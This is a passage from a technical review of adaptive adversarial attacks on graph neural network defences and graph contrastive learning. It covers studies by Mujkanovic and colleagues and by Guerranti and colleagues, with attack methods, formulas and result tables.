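Here $\nabla z$ is the classifier's gradient at the blended image. The attack now searches for a perturbation that works at the blends the classifier receives, not at $x$. The factor 0.6 doesn't change the step's direction, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The rest of the attack was plain PGD, with 50 steps of 1/255.

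| Test of Mixup Inference | Accuracy | Apparent gain over 42.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that ignores the defence | 63.4% | 20.9 points |
| Inventors' adaptive attack | about 57% | about 14.5 points |
| PGD through the blending | 43.9% | 1.4 points |

Even the last 1.4 points are doubtful, because Tramèr and colleagues expected more steps or repetitions to lower the figure further. They stopped there because each step has to run the classifier on every blend, which takes too much computation.

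## Seven defended graph neural networks under attacks built for them

Graph researchers kept testing defences with static attacks for years after the image results of 2017 and 2018. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences for graph neural networks and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. They grouped the defences by strategy and, before running any experiments, picked seven to test, usually the most cited of each kind. They then designed an attack for each one, and all seven proved less robust than their inventors had reported.

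Most of the seven are supervised models. Only GRAND, which learns to give consistent predictions across random alterations of the data, comes close to self-supervision, though it still needs labels. The study matters for self-supervised models because later tests of them followed its method. A filter that hides edges from the attacker's gradient causes the same problem whether the model was trained with labels or on a contrastive task.

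### How the defences work

Six of the seven modify the graph convolutional network (GCN), a basic graph network whose layers compute

$$H^{(l)}=\sigma\big(\hat A\,H^{(l-1)}W^{(l)}\big).$$

$H^{(l)}$ has one row for each node. $\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix with every node also linked to itself and with smaller entries for nodes that have many neighbours. $W^{(l)}$ is learned, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Multiplying by $\hat A$ is the message-passing step, where an adversarial edge does its harm.

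Three defences clean up the graph. Jaccard-GCN deletes an edge if the features of its two nodes overlap too little. In the version tested, it deletes an edge only if the nodes share no features. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation that keeps only the 50 strongest patterns of connection. ProGNN learns the edge weights along with the network's weights. Its loss favours a sparse, low-rank graph that stays close to the original and joins nodes with similar features.

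Another three defences change the network's layers. Before each layer, GNNGuard compares the current representations of connected nodes, lowers the weight of edges between dissimilar ones, and removes an edge if the cosine similarity is below 0.1. RGCN represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of a point and gives less weight to features with high variance. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the weighted sum over neighbours with a smooth version of the median, so a few outlying neighbours have less influence.

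GRAND changes the training. It erases the features of randomly chosen nodes, which gives $\hat X$, and spreads what is left across the graph over up to $K$ steps:

$$\bar X=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\hat A^k\hat X .$$

A small network without message passing turns each row of $\bar X$ into class probabilities. GRAND repeats this for $S$ random copies, with predictions $Z^{(1)},\dots,Z^{(S)}$, and adds a consistency term to the usual classification loss:

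$$\frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big\|Z^{(s)}-Z'\big\|^2 .$$

$Z'$ is the average prediction, sharpened towards the most likely class, and $\beta$ is the term's weight. The term uses no labels and resembles the matching of altered copies in contrastive learning, but it has no negatives and compares class probabilities instead of representations. GRAND's random alterations erase only features, whereas the attacks in this study change only edges.

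Several of the seven defenses rely on a property that separates adversarial edges from natural ones, such as low similarity between the nodes an edge joins. Often their designers had looked at edges from only one attack. An attacker who knows the property can search only among edges that look natural by that measure. *GPromptShield* (2026), which defends pretrained graph models adapted with learned prompts, gives the same explanation. It also describes an alternative that treats adversarial edges as out of distribution and trains a detector on edges generated by an attack. This avoids choosing a property by hand, but an attacker can still study the detector, so it also needs to be tested against attacks built for it.

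### Searching over edges

An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker can't change it slightly, as PGD changes a pixel. Nettack, which targets one node at a time, instead chooses changes greedily. It scores the possible changes on a simplified, linear GCN, makes the best one, and repeats until it has used up its budget. Because the scores come from that GCN rather than the defended model, a defence paper that reports accuracy under Nettack is usually reporting accuracy under a transfer attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues found transfer attacks so common in work on graphs that many papers did not mention using them.

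The paper's own greedy brute-force attack also targets one node. At each step, it tries every allowed single change on the defended model and keeps the most harmful one. This is slow, but it needs no stand-in model, and misleading gradients cannot affect it because it doesn't use gradients.

PGD can work on graphs if the attacker temporarily allows fractional edges. Each pair of nodes gets a number $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping that pair, which means adding an edge if there is none and removing it if there is one:

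$$\tilde A_{ij}=A_{ij}+(1-2A_{ij})\,p_{ij},\qquad \sum_{i<j}p_{ij}\le\Delta .$$

The attack computes gradients on the fractional graph, and after each step it projects the probabilities so that the expected number of changes stays within the budget $\Delta$. At the end, it samples ordinary graphs from the probabilities and keeps the most damaging one within the budget. Some of the damage may disappear at this point, because whole edges affect the model differently than fractional edges do.

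For poisoning, Metattack treats the training run as a differentiable computation, backpropagates through it to the adjacency matrix, and flips edges greedily. Mujkanovic and colleagues combined these gradients with PGD's fractional edges in an attack they called Meta-PGD, which was often stronger than Metattack. Running an evasion attack and training on the graph it produces takes less compute, but attacks that backpropagated through the training run nearly always did better.

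### Six steps to an adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues give their procedure as a guide for testing new defences:

1. Work out how the defence operates. A filter applied beforehand, an extra loss term and a modified layer may each need a different attack.
2. Probe for obvious weaknesses, using graphs perturbed for a related model or an attack without gradients.
3. Run a gradient-based attack on the defence itself. A quick prototype can use the fast gradient attack (FGA), which computes one gradient and flips the edges it ranks highest. PGD, Metattack and Meta-PGD come later.
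4. Fix the gradients by replacing or removing whatever makes them vanish, explode or mislead.
5. Choose a loss that rises as the attack gets closer to success.
6. Tune the attack's own settings. Metattack, for instance, could become weaker when it trained the network with the popular Adam optimiser and stronger with plain gradient descent.

Removing a component in step 4 is legitimate because it affects only the search, and the tester restores the full defence before measuring accuracy on the perturbed graph. Testers often remove filters, because a candidate edge below a defence's threshold has a gradient of zero. The attack on Soft-Median-GDC therefore dropped a step that keeps only the largest entries of the preprocessed adjacency matrix.

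Step 5 raises a difficulty that attacks on single images don't have. A global attack spends one budget across all test nodes, so a loss that averages the margin can reward it for pushing nodes that are already wrong even further from the right answer. Mujkanovic and colleagues often used a loss that flattens the margin at both ends:

$$L=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\tanh\Big(\max_{c\ne y_i}z_{i,c}-z_{i,y_i}\Big),$$

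where $T$ is the set of target nodes and $z_{i,c}$ is node $i$'s logit for class $c$. Raising a misclassified node's margin from 3 to 4 adds only 0.004 to its term. Raising another node's margin from −0.5 to 0.5, which turns a correct prediction into an error, adds 0.92. With the plain margin, both changes would have counted the same.

### SVD-GCN and the edges that its filter keeps

SVD-GCN builds on the observation that Nettack mainly disturbs the weak, high-frequency patterns of the adjacency matrix, which a low-rank approximation discards. The defence works against Nettack because the attack uses much of its budget on edges that never reach the network.

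For example, suppose a graph contains a hub with four neighbours that have no other links, and two separate pairs of linked nodes. The singular values of its adjacency matrix are 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the rest are zero. A rank-2 approximation therefore keeps the hub and its neighbours and erases both pairs. If an attacker joins the pairs into a chain, their largest singular value rises to only 1.62, so the approximation erases the new edge too. If the attacker instead links the hub to one of the pairs, the approximation keeps the new edge, with a weight of about 1.17.

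An adaptive attacker would like to find such edges by differentiating through the approximation, but the singular vectors are so sensitive to small changes in the matrix that these gradients are nearly useless. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the approximation, here written LRA, with something better behaved. They split the perturbed matrix into the clean matrix $A$ and the change $\delta A$, and used

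$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\;\approx\;\mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ\mathrm{Weight}(A).$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. The weights estimate how much of each change would survive:

$$\mathrm{Weight}(A)_{ij}=\frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2},\qquad P=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_kv_k^{\top},$$

with $v_1,\dots,v_r$ the leading eigenvectors of $A$, which the approximation keeps. $P_{ii}$ is close to 1 if these eigenvectors represent node $i$ well and close to 0 if they barely involve it. In the small graph, the hub has $P_{ii}=1$ and each node in a pair has 0. The edge between the pairs gets a weight of 0, and the edge from the hub gets 0.5. That is well short of the true 1.17, but it puts the two edges in the right order.

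Because $\mathrm{LRA}(A)$ and the weights stay fixed during the search, the gradient for each possible edge is the GCN's ordinary gradient multiplied by that edge's weight. An edge that the filter would erase gets almost no gradient, so the attack uses its budget on other edges. Including the same weights in Nettack's score also improved that attack.

The resulting attacks mostly connect nodes with many neighbours, about 20 on average, compared with 2 in the strongest global attacks on a plain GCN. On Cora ML, a version of the Cora citation network with 2,485 papers and 5,069 links, changing 2.5% of the edges before training reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24%. Changing 5% after training reduced it to 9%, which is worse than guessing at random among the seven classes.

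SVD-GCN's inventors had tried an adaptive attack, one of the few in this literature. They took the edges that Nettack changed and replaced the strongest components of that change with those of the clean graph. This produces a dense matrix of fractional weights instead of a graph with a few altered edges, so it far exceeds the usual budget. It still did less damage than the attack by Mujkanovic and colleagues, who needed about three days for a first working version, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

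### ProGNN and several small repairs

ProGNN had no single weakness to exploit. When Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PGD on a trained copy and then retrained ProGNN on the perturbed graph, the attack worked only if the retraining used the same random seed, because the perturbation was fitted to one set of weights. So they trained several copies from different seeds and had PGD attack a randomly chosen one at each step, which favoured changes that worked against all of them.

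Training that many copies took a lot of computation, mainly because of the loss term that keeps the learned graph low-rank. The researchers left this term out of the copies, which did not weaken the attack. They also left it out when backpropagating through training, since it isn't differentiable. PGD sometimes got stuck, so they restarted it from random points. Meta-PGD stalled early, so they started it from a perturbation that already worked well against a GCN. The attack succeeded only with all these changes combined, so a tester who gave up halfway would have overestimated ProGNN's robustness.

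### How much robustness was left

Accuracy at a single budget can be misleading, because a model may withstand small attacks but fail under larger ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against budget, using the strongest attack they had at each budget, and measured the area under that curve. For attacks on single nodes, they used the plain area. They sampled 120 target nodes of varied degree for each of five data splits and set the budget as a percentage of each node's neighbours, so a 70% budget let an attacker change seven edges around a node with ten neighbours.

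For global attacks they measured only the area above the accuracy $a_{\text{MLP}}$ of a network that ignores the graph:

$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db ,$$

where $c(b)$ is the accuracy at budget $b$, and $b_0$ is the budget at which it falls to $a_{\text{MLP}}$. Past that point, anyone using the model would do better to throw the graph away. They rescaled the area so that 0 matches the network without a graph and 1 means perfect accuracy, and called it the relative area under the curve.

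They also tuned each defence to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, and did the same for the undefended GCN. For the static comparison they attacked an ordinary GCN and passed the perturbed graph to each defence. Their global static test used the best of several attacks, which made it somewhat stronger than the tests in most earlier papers.

Switching from static to adaptive attacks reduced the area by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The scores below are for global attacks on Cora ML. In the transferred columns, the attacker designed the perturbation for the undefended GCN.

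| Model | Evasion, transferred from GCN | Evasion, built for the model | Poisoning, transferred from GCN | Poisoning, built for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (undefended) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| ProGNN | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
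| GRAND | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Every defence beats the undefended GCN under the transferred attacks. Under evasion attacks built for each model, Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and GNNGuard do worse than the GCN, and ProGNN only equals it. Across budgets and both datasets, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost half of the defences did worse than no defence.

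Soft-Median-GDC kept the largest share of its lead over the GCN under evasion attacks, though that lead still shrank from 0.19 to 0.08. The original estimate of its robustness may have been less inflated because its inventors had already tested it with gradient attacks on the defence itself, but the new attacks still lowered that estimate. GRAND's lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.02 on Cora ML, but it did better on Citeseer, another citation network. Its consistency training may therefore help somewhat, but a result that depends this much on the dataset is weak evidence that such training improves robustness in general.

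Even these remaining leads could overstate the defences' advantage over the GCN. All the scores are upper bounds on robustness, and the GCN's is probably the tightest, because researchers had been refining attacks on GCNs for years. The attack on each defence had been in development for only days or weeks, so a better one might still lower that defence's score.

In the study, models with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust, whereas researchers often report a trade-off between the two for images.

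### Two verdicts on GNNGuard

GNNGuard fell from second-best of the seven defences to second-worst when the evasion attacks changed from static to adaptive. *GNNGuard* (2020) had reported an average improvement of 15.3% over earlier defences, but a reviewer of the paper warned that attackers often break such heuristic defences easily once they adapt to them. The reviewer suggested that Metattack could favour edges between nodes with similar representations, or compute its gradients through GNNGuard's edge weights.

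GNNGuard's inventors tried an attack that favoured similar nodes. The defence seemed to pass, keeping 71.4% accuracy on Cora against 65.3% for the undefended network. Mujkanovic and colleagues followed the reviewer's other suggestion more closely and took gradients through the defence, after raising a small constant in it that had made the computation unstable. Their attacks joined nodes with very similar features, as the reviewer had expected. They also deleted more edges than usual, with deletions making up about 14% of the changes in attacks on single nodes, compared with 2% for the GCN. Under this more thorough attack, GNNGuard did worse than the undefended network, though the two tests used different underlying networks and budgets.

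For *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments in which the attacks used fixed stand-in models. On three citation networks, GNNGuard was still the best defence and GRAND the second best. When the attacker could change one edge, GNNGuard misclassified an average of 5.0% of the target nodes under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning. The strongest one-edge evasion attack on an undefended GCN succeeded on 32% of the targets in Cora.

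Ngo and colleagues tested defences in a setting where neither side knows the other's model, and they explicitly excluded attacks designed around a defence's mechanism. This setting matters in practice, but their ranking cannot show how robust GNNGuard is in the worst case. They also included a crude attack that picks edges by node degree and features, without using gradients or a stand-in model. It was the most effective attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models, which made them doubt how much attack design has progressed. Another likely explanation is that the optimised attacks chose edges that the defences remove, as Nettack did against SVD-GCN.

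They did run an adaptive version of one attack, PR-BCD (a form of PGD for large graphs), against RGCN and one other defence, but it made little difference. With one edge changed on Cora, the adaptive version fooled RGCN on 27.7% of target nodes and the transferred version on 32.4%. The lower adaptive figure is probably due more to a weak search than to a robust model.

GNNGuard got a perfect score on Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. It deleted every edge, so no attack could affect its predictions by changing the graph. The score doesn't reflect any accuracy lost by deleting the edges, because the benchmark counts only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. The relative area under the curve would be about zero for a model that ignores the graph.

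### Perturbed graphs as a minimum test

Mujkanovic and colleagues also tried the strongest global attack on each model against all the others. In 15 of the 16 comparisons (eight models in two settings), the attack built for the target did at least as well as any other. The exception was the undefended GCN under poisoning, where the attack built for ProGNN left a score of 0.10 and the GCN's own attack left 0.12. The ProGNN poisoning attack worked well on almost every model, leaving all scores between 0.10 and 0.15. Averaging over several differently trained copies may have made it less specific to its target.

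They published the perturbed graphs as a quick first test for new defences. If any of the graphs removes a defence's advantage, the tester knows the defence is not robust in the worst case without days of work designing an attack. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of robustness. If SVD-GCN were new and a tester had only the graphs built for the other models, the strongest of these would leave it at 0.14 under poisoning and 0.25 under evasion, slightly better than the undefended GCN. The attack built for SVD-GCN leaves it at 0.02, but later comparisons have scored it on transferred attacks alone.

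That attack also barely lowers the scores of the other seven models, which stay between 0.48 and 0.55. A single set of graphs is unlikely to expose every defence, because graphs that get past one filter may work poorly against another model.

### What the study left out

Both main datasets are small citation networks because most of the defences could not run on much larger graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested a variant of Jaccard-GCN that compares features by cosine similarity on a network of about 169,000 papers. The variant showed some robustness to a transferred attack but did slightly worse than a plain GCN under an adaptive one. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to small graphs, though the test covered only one defence and used one random seed.

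The attacks changed only edges, not node features, because few of the defences claimed to protect features. The study also left out adversarial training, following Tramèr and colleagues. This omission is significant because adversarial training held up best when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested image defences. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a graph network trained on attacked graphs would keep its gains.

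Some newer graph defences come with adaptive tests. *RGDM* (2026) uses a diffusion model to generate additional graph structure for training. In its standard test, the attacker changes the graph before this step. In its adaptive test, the attacker knows about the step and runs Metattack on the augmented graph at a perturbation rate of 25%. The defence still improved on the underlying network by a statistically significant margin on every dataset. *RGDM* limits this claim to the tested attacks at that perturbation rate and does not guarantee robustness to other white-box attacks.

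## Graph contrastive learning under attacks on encoder and classifier together

Graph contrastive learning gained an early reputation for robustness from a synthetic task and from attacks computed on other networks. Guerranti and colleagues retested it on real graphs, using attacks that differentiate through the trained encoder and its linear head together. Most of the contrastive models they tested were no more robust than ordinary supervised networks, and several were less robust. But one model, DGI, lost far less accuracy than the supervised baseline on every dataset where they tried it.

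### The early claims

*Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (2020) introduced GraphCL, a pretraining method for whole graphs, similar to SimCLR. It makes altered copies of each graph by dropping nodes, changing edges, masking features or cutting out a subgraph. The paper claimed that this pretraining also makes graph networks more robust, and tested the claim on a synthetic task, counting a graph's connected components (the pieces with no edges between them). *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) used the same task and describes its graphs as random, with one, two or three components and the same feature on every node.

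The attacks came from *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018). RandSampling adds or deletes edges at random. GradArgmax is a white-box attack that changes the edges with the largest gradients. RL-S2V queries the model repeatedly and uses reinforcement learning to learn which edges to change, without using the model's gradients. Each cell below gives percent accuracy without GraphCL pretraining, then with it.

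| Attack | Two-layer network | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 / 94.7 | 98.2 / 98.3 | 98.9 / 99.0 |
| RandSampling | 78.7 / 80.7 | 92.3 / 92.6 | 95.1 / 97.4 |
| GradArgmax | 69.5 / 69.3 | 64.6 / 89.3 | 95.8 / 97.0 |
| RL-S2V | 42.9 / 42.2 | 41.9 / 61.7 | 70.2 / 84.9 |

GradArgmax and RL-S2V both choose their changes using the model they attack, so the test was not purely static. The gain from pretraining was large with three layers but vanished under both attacks with two. With four layers, GradArgmax did slightly less harm to the network without pretraining than random changes did. RL-S2V found many more errors there, so GradArgmax had clearly missed some. The task is a bigger limitation, because counting components has little in common with classifying papers or molecules. Guerranti and colleagues make the same objection.

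Jovanović, Faber and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, made robustness an explicit aim of training. Their method, GROC, makes two copies of a graph with random features masked, then computes the gradient of the contrastive loss with respect to each edge. It removes the edges whose removal should raise the loss most, adds the absent edges whose insertion should raise it most, and trains on the result. To keep the search small, it handles ten nodes at a time and considers adding only edges that link one of them to the neighbourhood of another.

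Jovanović and colleagues tested GROC with Nettack, computed on a separate two-layer GCN, on 40 target nodes per dataset. With five changes per target on Cora, GROC kept 37.5% accuracy, a supervised GCN 26.0%, and GRACE, a similar contrastive method that removes edges at random, 23.5%. On Cora, then, randomly altered copies of the graph gave no robustness even against a transfer attack, and GROC's gain came from the adversarially altered ones. GROC had lower clean accuracy than GRACE (77.0% against 81.6%), and on Citeseer its robustness gain was gone by the fifth change. Jovanović and colleagues called these results preliminary and planned to try more attacks. The results don't show how well GROC would withstand an attack that used its own gradients.

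In *Learning Robust Representation through Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) also trained on adversarial copies, made with a version of Metattack. With one Nettack change per target on Cora, their method beat DGI by 5.5 points and a GCN by 16. They also tested it against Metattack itself, so part of the evidence comes from an attack much like the one used in training.

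### Five training tasks

Guerranti and colleagues tested GraphCL and four other methods, which differ in what they ask the encoder to match.

DGI (Deep Graph Infomax) encodes a graph twice, once as it is and once with the features scrambled but the edges unchanged. It averages the real graph's node representations $h_i$ and turns the average into a summary vector $s$. A small scoring function $D$ then learns to recognise which node representations belong with that summary. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

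$$-\sum_i\log D(h_i,s)\;-\;\sum_j\log\big(1-D(\tilde h_j,s)\big),$$

where the $\tilde h_j$ come from the scrambled graph. $D$ outputs a probability, and training pushes it towards 1 for real nodes and 0 for scrambled ones. DGI never asks for the same representation from two altered copies.

InfoGraph applies a similar idea to collections of graphs. It matches each node with the summary of its own graph and treats pairings with other graphs' summaries as mismatches.

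GCA matches each node's representations in two copies of the graph. It makes the copies by removing edges and masking features at random, and is more likely to alter those that seem unimportant, such as edges between nodes with few connections.

AD-GCL learns which edges to remove:

$$\min_{T}\max_{f}\; I\big(f(G);f(t(G))\big),\qquad t(G)\sim T(G).$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one representation contains about another. A second network, $T$, deletes edges so that the copy $t(G)$ contains as little information as possible about the original $G$, while the encoder $f$ is trained to keep the two in agreement. This is a form of adversarial training, but it prepares the encoder only for missing edges. GCA has the same limitation. Real attacks often rely heavily on adding edges, as Jovanović and colleagues confirmed for Nettack.

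### The attack

Guerranti and colleagues trained every model 15 times from different random weights, using the settings from its original implementation. They then let the attacker change 5% of the edges. For a contrastive model, the attacker's gradient passes through both the linear head and the frozen encoder, so the attack is tailored to the representation that model has learned.

PGD on a graph stores a number for every pair of nodes. OGB-arXiv, the largest graph in the study, has 169,343 papers and so about 14.3 billion pairs. Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD) avoids storing them all by working on one random block of pairs at a time. It takes a gradient step on the flip probabilities in the block and projects them back within the budget. It then keeps the pairs that still look useful, replaces the rest with new random ones, and repeats. Its memory use grows with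 the block size instead of the square of the number of nodes, and its inventors have run it on graphs with up to 100 million nodes.

The greedy version, GR-BCD, spreads the budget over several rounds. In each round it draws a random block and flips the edges with the most promising gradients. Because it flips whole edges, it loses nothing by rounding at the end, but it cannot recover budget used on a poor early choice.

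To compare models that have different clean accuracies, Guerranti and colleagues report the relative accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy, divided by clean accuracy. A fall from 80% to 60% is a relative drop of 25%.

### Results on whole graphs

The graph-classification tests used three collections of proteins and other molecules, called PROTEINS, NCI1 and DD. There were two supervised baselines, GCN and GIN, a graph network that sums its neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. These are the results on NCI1:

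| Model | Clean accuracy | Random flips | PGD | PR-BCD | GR-BCD | Largest relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (supervised) | 74.67% | 68.12% | 52.69% | 33.91% | 49.47% | 54.59% |
| GIN (supervised) | 76.04% | 54.47% | 71.59% | 38.65% | 43.99% | 49.17% |
| GraphCL | 73.09% | 59.43% | 68.32% | 32.20% | 37.09% | 55.94% |
| InfoGraph | 66.87% | 50.88% | 30.68% | 14.71% | 41.13% | 78.10% |
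| AD-GCL | 71.79% | 58.12% | 50.32% | 14.35% | 54.52% | 80.01% |

AD-GCL fell from 71.79% to 14.35%. NCI1 has only two classes, so guessing would have done much better.

The static and adaptive tests lead to opposite conclusions about whether the contrastive models are more robust than GIN. Under random flips, GIN lost 28% of its accuracy and the three contrastive models lost between 19% and 24%, so contrastive training seems to help. Under the strongest adaptive attack on each model, GIN lost 49% and the contrastive models lost between 56% and 80%.

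GIN and GraphCL are the fairest comparison because their encoders have the same number of layers and width on these datasets. GraphCL dropped further than GIN on all three datasets, by 8.7 points on PROTEINS, 6.8 on NCI1 and 0.8 on DD. Only the NCI1 gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs. GraphCL's pretraining therefore did not improve robustness on these datasets and perhaps reduced it.

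In the other comparisons, the models differ in architecture as well as training task. On NCI1, GIN had 12 layers of 512 units, AD-GCL five layers of 32, and the GCN four layers of 128. The ranking also depends on the dataset. On PROTEINS, AD-GCL again had the largest drop (64%) and the GCN the smallest (8%), while on DD the GCN had the largest (88%) and AD-GCL the smallest (62%). Averaged over the three datasets, the drops were 50% for the GCN, 51% for GIN, 57% for GraphCL, 66% for InfoGraph and 69% for AD-GCL.

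What counts as an error on NCI1 is somewhat uncertain. Its molecules have about 30 bonds on average, so a 5% budget allows one or two changed bonds. "Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations", which introduced GraphCL, had already found that randomly changing edges during training hurt performance on this dataset. It suggested that adding or removing a single bond can produce a very different compound or an invalid one. Some of the "adversarial" molecules may therefore deserve a different label, and a model would be right to change its answer for them. This affects the absolute figures more than the comparison between models, since the same rule applied to all of them.

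### Results on single nodes

For node classification, Guerranti and colleagues ran random flips, PR-BCD and GR-BCD. The table gives relative accuracy drops under random flips and then under the stronger of the two adaptive attacks.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (supervised) | 1.3% / 23.5% | 2.1% / 25.5% | 1.3% / 24.3% |
| GraphCL | 1.6% / 24.0% | 1.6% / 21.9% | 1.9% / 27.3% |
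| GCA | 1.0% / 22.1% | 1.5% / 27.5% | 3.2% / 27.8% |
| DGI | 0.7% / 9.1% | 0.4% / 7.5% | 0.9% / 5.3% |

On Citeseer, GCA loses less accuracy than the GCN under random flips (1.54% against 2.09%) but more under the adaptive attack (27.51% against 25.46%). Neither ranking is certain. After the adaptive attack, accuracy was 43.61% for GCA and 47.69% for the GCN, with standard deviations of just over 2 points across runs, and clean accuracy varied too. If clean and attacked accuracy vary independently, the 2.05-point gap between the two drops is only about 1.4 standard errors. The gap under random flips is even smaller relative to its uncertainty. On Cora and Pubmed, the order is the same under random flips and the adaptive attack.

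The increase in damage is far larger than this noise. Both models lost about 2% to random flips on Citeseer and more than 25% to the adaptive attack. A researcher who tested only random flips would have concluded that both were nearly immune to a 5% change in the graph.

### Why DGI held up

DGI lost 9.08% of its accuracy on Cora, falling from 83.24% to 75.69%, while the GCN lost 23.50%. DGI's lead over the GCN is many times the variation between runs, and DGI led on all four node-classification datasets.

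Part of the difference could come from the encoder. On Cora, DGI's encoder has a single layer, so a new edge mostly affects the two nodes it joins. The GCN has two layers, so a new edge also affects those nodes' neighbours. But Guerranti and colleagues also gave GraphCL one layer of 512 units on Cora and Citeseer, with the same learning rate as DGI, and its drops were 24.0% and 21.9%. Depth and width alone can't explain why DGI did better.

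Guerranti and colleagues tentatively suggest that the training task is responsible, because DGI learns to tell a real graph from a corrupted one instead of matching two altered copies. The comparison with GraphCL fits this idea but does not establish the mechanism. DGI's corruption changes features but not edges, so the encoder is never trained on the kind of change the attacker makes. InfoGraph, whose task is close to DGI's, was among the most fragile models on PROTEINS and NCI1, though it classifies whole graphs and has a deeper encoder.

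A stronger attack might still close the gap. To match the GCN's relative drop on Cora, it would have to lower DGI by another 12 points, to about 64%. Both adaptive attacks harmed DGI more than random flips did, so there is no obvious sign that they failed. However, they were general-purpose, and nobody had worked on an attack specifically for DGI. An easy further check would be to test DGI on the graphs perturbed for GraphCL and the GCN.

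Transfer attacks give mixed evidence on DGI's robustness. *ASPECT* (Li, Yang and Chen, 2026) combined a transferred Metattack with random feature masking. DGI's average drop across six datasets was 9.1%, the smallest among the 16 existing methods compared. In Guo and colleagues' Nettack tests on Cora, DGI led a GCN by 10.5 points after one change per target but by only 1.5 after four, when both were below 28%. DGI's advantage may therefore hold against an attack that spreads a small budget over the whole graph but not against one that concentrates on a single node.

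### Weak points in the study

The only static attack in Guerranti and colleagues' tables is random flipping. They also call local attacks such as Nettack insufficient, but report no results for Nettack or any other transfer attack. Their results therefore show how much testing with random noise overestimates robustness, and can't be compared with the 40% difference that Mujkanovic and colleagues measured between transferred and adaptive attacks.

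Their discussion also understates how well the contrastive models did. It describes them as generally the worst or second worst on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, but DGI was the best on all three, and the GCN was second worst on Cora and Citeseer.

The results for OGB-arXiv appear in two tables that disagree. In the summary table, the GCN falls from 52.39% to 9.08%, a drop of 82.67%, and GraphCL drops by 72.65%. In the complete table, the GCN falls from 68.22% to 49.58%, a drop of 27.33%, and GraphCL drops by 41.75%. GraphCL is therefore more robust than the GCN in the summary table but less robust in the complete one, and the text matches the summary table. The complete table looks more credible. Bini and Marchand-Maillet (2025), in *Self-Supervised Graph Learning via Spectral Bootstrapping and Laplacian-Based Augmentations*, list a supervised GCN at 71.74% on this dataset, much closer to 68.22%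 than to 52.39%, though the data splits differ. DGI's drop is 11.45% in both tables, so its lead doesn't depend on which is right.

An adaptive attack can also do less harm than a random one. On NCI1, PGD had access to every weight in the network but left GIN with 71.59% accuracy, while random flips left it with 54.47%. PGD was also weaker than random flips against GraphCL on NCI1. The cause was probably the way PGD was set up rather than a lack of usable gradients, because PR-BCD also uses fractional edges and reduced GIN's accuracy to 38.65%. If PGD had been the only adaptive attack, GIN would have looked almost unaffected, with a drop of 6%.

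PR-BCD was usually the strongest attack, but on PROTEINS, GR-BCD reduced GraphCL's accuracy to 40.29%, compared with 49.48% under PR-BCD. Guerranti and colleagues report the lowest average accuracy across attacks for each model. In graph classification, counting a graph as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeded on it could have tightened these bounds without running new attacks.

They also did not cover poisoning. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes CLGA, a poisoning attack that needs no labels and flips edges to increase the contrastive loss.

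### The attacks in papers of 2025 and 2026

Robustness claims for new self-supervised graph methods still often rest on static attacks. Bini and Marchand-Maillet cite the study by Guerranti and colleagues to explain why adversarial attacks are useful, and they tested their own method, LaplaceGNN, on Cora with four attacks: random changes, DICE (which deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them), GF-Attack and Metattack. LaplaceGNN had 87.00% accuracy under GF-Attack after changes equal to 20% of the edges, which they describe as strong resistance to gradient-based attacks. But *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a survey, classes GF-Attack as black-box and explains that it works from the graph's filter and the node features, so this result is little evidence of resistance to attacks that follow LaplaceGNN's gradients. Under Metattack at the same rate, LaplaceGNN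 had 74.07% accuracy and a GCN had 31.04%. Bini and Marchand-Maillet leave more extensive attacks to future work.

Li and colleagues also relied on a transfer attack in 2026. They computed Metattack on a fixed stand-in model, changed 10% of the edges, and masked 10% of the feature entries at random. The robust version of their method, ASPECT-S, had an average drop of 6.5%, compared with 11.0% for the plain version. ASPECT-S trains on perturbations found by searching for changes that raise its own contrastive loss. For an adaptive test, Li and colleagues therefore only needed to add the linear head to this search.

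*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) tests its method, CoLAT, against a different kind of attack, LafAK, which corrupts training labels and leaves the graph unchanged.

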